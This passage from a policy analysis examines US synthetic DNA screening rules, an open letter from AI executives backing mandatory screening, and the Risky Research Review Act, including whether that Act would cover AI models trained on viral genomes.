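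Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI explains that to qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with a system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves, but NIST will now red-team both suppliers and screening systems.

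The policy tightens the rules for benchtop machines. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for working offline. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines or accept them as trade-ins but does not require it, so the many already in laboratories remain a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised this concern in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*.

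The penalties resemble those of the July 2026 policy on high-risk research: loss of funding, ineligibility for up to five years and possible suits under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The policy does much of what S. 3741 would do for the university's order, and in some respects more, since S. 3741 has no explicit rule on keeping records. It doesn't cover the start-up's order, because it is a condition on federal money and the start-up takes none. The policy is supposed to encourage suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to make them do so. A supplier with federally funded customers may well find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to take on the cost.

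The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated that the government funds about 75% of life sciences research, so the policy should reach most of the legitimate market. But it could still miss a person planning an attack, who does not need a grant and will look for a seller that doesn't screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, meaning that a bad actor should be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Certification that covers only part of the market could undermine this goal if the list of certified suppliers is public, because it would also reveal which suppliers are not certified.

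A later president could also rewrite the policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued for a statute for this reason. Companies will be reluctant to invest in screening if the requirement may change with each administration. The 18 months of uncertainty between the executive order and the new policy support this point.

### The June 2026 open letter

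On June 4, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter it had helped organize. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. They asked Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider their own rules in the meantime.

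The letter says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, but it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It bases its case for screening on the trend in AI and on the claim that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. Consistent with this claim, the signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Richard Ebright, a longstanding critic of risky pathogen research.

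The letter also calls for suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past screening, including one assembled from pieces that looked harmless separately. These records are probably the best available answer to AI-designed sequences that screening misses, and they should deter some people from trying.

The chief executives of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter. Their support gives it more weight, because it is easy for AI companies to support a rule that other companies would have to follow. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have also endorsed S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, included the bill in a package of endorsed bills (NSCEB, 2026). In September, OpenAI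 endorsed three other bills in that package but not S. 3741, although Altman had signed the letter.

Three weeks after the letter appeared, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted it in his own letter to the head of OSTP. His letter covered the synthesis and trade of nucleic acids as well as AI (Ossoff, 2026).

### Objections

A mandate would make every seller pay for screening. The usual reply is that responsible companies already pay for it and lose business to those that don't. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argued that a mandate would protect American firms, because a foreign competitor would have to meet the same standard or lose access to the world's largest market. This argument is convincing for a large company such as Twist but less so for a new entrant without a compliance department, which is presumably why S.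 3741 offers technical help and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

Established firms' support is also a reason for some caution. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry comes to shape the rules for its own benefit, among the risks. Aclid, another endorser of S. 3741, sells screening software. That doesn't make the bill wrong, but Commerce should not let the endorsers write the standards alone.

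NIST's duties under the November policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, told *Science* that the agency had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money, as 王 reported. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a heavy workload for university biosafety officers. Both still welcomed the policy.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because an American law cannot stop a company in another country from selling to a customer in a third. S. 2400 and S. 3741 would both cover foreign firms that ship to the United States, and Hopkins argues that this could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign firms want access to the US market. However, suing an uncooperative seller overseas would be difficult. S. 3741 also leaves out American companies' sales to foreign customers, which NTI wants a merged bill to cover.

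The technology changes quickly, so a length threshold or a list of sequences can be out of date soon after an agency publishes it. Esvelt objected to the November policy's 50-nucleotide cutoff because someone could split an order into shorter pieces. S. 3741 handles these problems better than the other bills because it leaves the details to regulations, requires a review every two years and provides for detecting split orders. The November policy calls for a review only every four years. Screening AI-designed sequences depends largely on whether NIST can produce tools that assess a sequence by its function. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening systems against such sequences.

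Even a perfect screening system would not catch everything because, as Gronvall pointed out, there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. She supports screening as one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

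## The Risky Research Review Act: a board to approve federal funding

The Risky Research Review Act would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, and no other federal agency could fund the riskiest research without the Board's approval. This review would happen earlier than under a screening law, which covers orders and may miss a laboratory that alters a virus it already has.

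Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the first version, S. 4667, in July 2024. His cosponsor was Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate homeland security committee. The current version is S. 854, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025).

### The COVID-19 dispute

The bill grew out of the argument over how the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH had funded research on engineered coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. Paul has long linked that research to the origin of the virus, which is still in dispute. In *A Risky Review of Research*, a critique of the bill, biosecurity and biosafety specialists Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) noted that NIH had judged that the federal review policy of the time did not cover the Wuhan work.

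So the agency that funded the research also decided that the research needed no special review. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican who sponsors the House companion bill, argued in the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul Reintroduces Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act* (2025) that NIH had shown it could not properly review risky applications. This is a good argument for an outside reviewer, wherever the virus came from.

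Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the bill could have prevented the pandemic if it had been law ten years earlier, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act to Oversee Gain-of-Function Research Advances*. He is right only if the virus came from a laboratory experiment that depended on American money and the Board would have refused to fund it.

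Paul is still pursuing the issue. On July 29, 2026, his committee questioned Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious disease institute, at a hearing on gain-of-function funding. *Rand Paul to 'confront' Fauci with hearing on gain-of-function funding* (Zimmermann, 2026) had previewed the hearing. Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

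### What changed in the negotiations with Peters

Peters has argued more generally that life sciences research can protect people's health but needs proper safeguards. Paul revised the bill in negotiations with Peters before the committee voted in September 2024, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*.

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024) prints the original text and its replacement together. The original counted research as high-risk if it "could pose a threat to public health, safety, or national security", which might cover much of ordinary microbiology. It also counted collecting or monitoring potential pandemic pathogens, so scientists sampling bats or tracking an outbreak would have needed approval. The replacement dropped both provisions. It also changed the definition of gain-of-function research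 from "research" to "a research experiment", gave a biosafety expert a seat on the Board and added a faster route for emergencies. The 2025 text is nearly identical to the replacement.

### The Board

The president would appoint nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. Only the executive director would need Senate confirmation. Members could serve up to two four-year terms, and the president could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty or incapacity. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) instead describes eight members, all confirmed by the Senate.

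Nobody could join the Board within three years of working for the federal government. No more than four members at a time could have worked for any of five organizations, including the Defense Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The Board could hire up to 25 staff, and the bill authorizes $30 million a year for it through 2035.

### A grant's path through the system

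Take a university that asks NIH for money to study which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals.

1. The university states, under penalty of perjury, whether the project will be high-risk life sciences research and whether the university is doing any active research with a select agent. If either answer is yes, it must also disclose who funds all its active research.
2. NIH reviews the answer about risk and certifies that it is valid, whether the answer is yes or no. If it is yes, NIH sends the proposal to the Board.
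3. NIH notifies the Board at least 30 days before it plans to make the award. It must do this for every life sciences award, including those that nobody considers risky.
4. For a high-risk project, the Board has 120 days from the notice to approve or refuse the funding by majority vote. It also sets minimum requirements for containment, security and the vetting of staff.
5. The Board tells NIH its decision within five days. NIH may ask for a meeting to discuss it, but the decision is binding.

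The Board must weigh eleven factors, none of which is decisive on its own. They include threats to public health and national security, the expected benefits, and whether a safer method could produce the same benefits.

The bill has no general rule for a missed deadline. NIH cannot pay for a high-risk project without approval, so the grant would presumably have to wait. But if the research addresses a public health emergency or a specific national security concern, an agency that has asked for a fast review and heard nothing after 15 days can fund the work temporarily.

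The university's duties continue after it receives the funding. If it notices that a project it had declared safe may be high-risk, it must pause the work within 24 hours and send NIH a written explanation within five days. The work can resume if NIH decides that the project isn't high-risk. Otherwise, the Board has another 120 days to decide whether the funding may continue.

An applicant that knowingly gives a false answer, or knowingly fails to report a change promptly, would face proceedings that could bar it from federal funding. An agency employee who knowingly breaks the certification rules would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance.

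### Whether computer modelling counts

The bill never mentions AI, so whether it covers design tools depends on its general definitions. It defines "life sciences research" to include bioinformatics (the computational analysis of biological data) and the study of a virus. A federally funded project to train a model on viral genomes would therefore require at least the attestation and the 30-day notice.

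It would need the Board's approval only if it were also high-risk. Research can qualify as high-risk in two ways. One is by being gain-of-function research, meaning a "research experiment" that may make a high-consequence pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The bill doesn't define "experiment", but this probably doesn't cover purely computational work, because running a model doesn't change a virus.

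The other way is as DURC "involving a high-consequence pathogen". The bill defines DURC as research likely to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misuse with little or no modification, which is close to the 2024 policy's definition. A list of viral designs is information, and a trained model is a technology. The definition gives thirteen examples, such as research that could make a pathogen harder to detect or help it evade immunity, and doesn't limit them to laboratory experiments.

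Koblentz and colleagues pointed out that these examples already include making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, so the separate gain-of-function category is redundant. They were criticizing the drafting, but the overlap also matters for AI, because the word "experiment" excludes very little if the same project can qualify as DURC.

It is less clear whether a project with no physical virus "involves" a pathogen. The bill lists fifteen pathogens or groups of them, including Ebola, smallpox, the plague bacterium and influenza A (except seasonal strains). It also covers certain select agents, and any natural or synthetic pathogen that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. An applicant could reasonably argue that a genome file is not a pathogen. But the Board must consider a project's "information risks" separately from its "material risks", so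 the drafters were clearly thinking about dangerous knowledge. This clause doesn't settle the question, because physical experiments produce dangerous knowledge too.

Both the revised 2024 text and the 2025 text give the Board "final and ultimate authority" in disputes over whether research is high-risk and how to interpret the definitions. By majority vote, the Board could also add pathogens to the list or new categories of research to DURC, after publishing them in the Federal Register. For example, it could add the training of virus design models as a category, but it could not use this power to regulate projects without federal funding.

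### Three projects

The following are readings of the text, since no Board exists to rule on it.

**A federal grant to train a design model on viral sequences.** A university wants to train a model on the genomes of sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19, to predict which mutations would help them escape immunity. This would probably need the Board's approval as DURC, because sarbecoviruses are on the list and immune escape is one of the thirteen examples. The university's best counterargument is that somebody would still have to build and test a predicted virus, which is much more than a minor modification. But the Board could reject that argument, and it could review the proposal even if the university and NIH had both called it low-risk. The case for requiring approval would be much weaker for a general protein model whose training data happened to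 include some viruses.

If the Board approved the grant, it could attach conditions. A containment level would be irrelevant to software, but security controls and staff vetting could limit who may use or copy the model. The bill would be stricter on computational work than the July 2026 policy, which generally does not regulate it.

The Board would have no power over the same model if it were built with private money, because the bill covers only "amounts awarded by an agency" through a grant, contract or similar instrument. If the developer also applied for federal life sciences funding and declared high-risk or select agent work, it would have to disclose who funded its other research. The Board could ask for more information but could not stop the private project.

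A company's free use of a government supercomputer probably wouldn't count as federal funding under the current text. The original 2024 text counted an agency's "in-kind contribution", which could have included computing time, but the replacement removed those words.

**A federal grant to make the model's designs in a laboratory** would need approval under either definition if the designs were for sarbecoviruses that might spread better or cause worse disease, whether a person, a university's model or a company's model had proposed the changes. A design for a virus unlike anything on the list could also need approval, but only if someone judged in advance that it would probably spread widely and make people seriously ill, which is hard to know before anyone has made it. The 24-hour pause would be most useful here, because the laboratory would have to stop if the virus turned out to be more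 dangerous than expected. If a private sponsor paid for the laboratory work, the Board would again have no say.

### Delay

Koblentz and colleagues concluded that the revised bill was better than the original but still did more harm than good. They warned that the Board could take up to 150 days over a high-risk proposal, adding the 30 days' notice to the 120 days of review. This looks like a miscount, because the 120 days begin when the Board receives the notice and so include the 30. An agency that gave the minimum notice would wait about three months past its planned award date, which is still a long time for a laboratory paying staff between grants.

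Their other argument about delay is stronger. Agencies would have to check every negative answer, and the penalties would encourage them to check slowly. Nervous applicants might also declare ordinary projects high-risk to be safe, and the resulting backlog would delay reviews of projects that really are high-risk.

Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist who supports the bill, said its definitions covered less than 0.1% of biomedical research. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published this figure without showing a calculation. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the research that would need a Board vote. The attestation, certification and notice requirements would apply to all federally funded life sciences research, on which agencies spent $42.5 billion in 2020. The Board's 25 staff would receive all the notices.

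### Power over ordinary research

The three critics also objected that the Board could veto funding for any life sciences project, risky or not. The Board's power under the bill is slightly narrower. It could take up any proposal, and the agency would have to withhold the money until the Board reached a final decision. But the bill describes the Board's binding decisions as decisions about high-risk research, so the Board would probably have to classify a project as high-risk before refusing it. This may not limit the Board much in practice, because it makes the final decision on classification.

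This power lets the Board correct a funder that classifies its own grant too leniently, which it could not do if it saw only the projects agencies chose to send it. Supporters' main example of such a mistake is NIH's decision about Wuhan. A better version of the bill might let the Board take up any proposal but require a written finding within, say, two weeks that the proposal is high-risk.

### Political pressure

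Two congressional committees would have access to any record the Board held or created. The Board would also have to brief them every quarter and answer a request from any member of Congress within 30 days. Koblentz and colleagues thought these provisions would leave the Board open to political pressure. Its power to audit past grants also seemed to them designed to reopen the Wuhan case. Redfield and Moffit praised the same briefings and deadlines as "real transparency".

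The limits on removing members would offer some protection, and the president would have to consider recommendations from both parties' leaders on the two committees. But scientists who expect a senator to read their proposals may avoid controversial work even if the Board is fair.

The critics warned that researchers could also turn to private or foreign sponsors, who might exercise little or no oversight. This is a particular problem for computational work, because a modelling group can change sponsors without having to find another high-containment laboratory.

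### Expertise and day-to-day safety

The critics also feared that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the scientists who understand this research best. Under the bill, taking part in high-risk research is a potential conflict, but it would not automatically disqualify ordinary board members, who might only have to sit out certain decisions. The executive director must not have taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years.

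Gillum returned to the bill in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2025), objecting that it focused on the start of research rather than on how the research is carried out. The objection is mostly fair because the bill creates no program of laboratory inspections, although the Board would set safety requirements and could read annual reports.

Supporters mainly answer that self-regulation has already failed. Jay Bhattacharya, who endorsed the bill as a Stanford professor and later became director of NIH, said scientists would lose their "carte blanche to regulate themselves". Paul argued in the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) that a permanent board would be better than an outright ban because it could judge whether research was good or bad. He also noted that a law would outlast any one administration. The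 July 2026 policy bans funding for research that the Board might have approved with conditions.

### Progress in Congress

The Senate homeland security committee approved S. 4667 8 to 1 on September 25, 2024, and formally reported it on December 5. The full Senate never voted on it, and it expired a month later.

Paul, by then the committee's chairman, introduced S. 854 on March 5, 2025, with Peters again as cosponsor. Griffith introduced the companion, H.R. 1864, the same day. The new Senate text moved House oversight of the Board to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Griffith chaired a subcommittee.

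The Senate committee approved S. 854 by 11 to 2 on July 30, 2025. Peters had urged fellow Democrats to support it, but Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Andy Kim of New Jersey voted no, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. Paul reported the bill without changes on September 17, and it went onto the Senate's calendar of bills ready for a vote.

CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December, and H.R. 1864 does not seem to have left committee. The executive branch's restrictions may have made the bill less urgent for senators who would otherwise have pushed for a vote.
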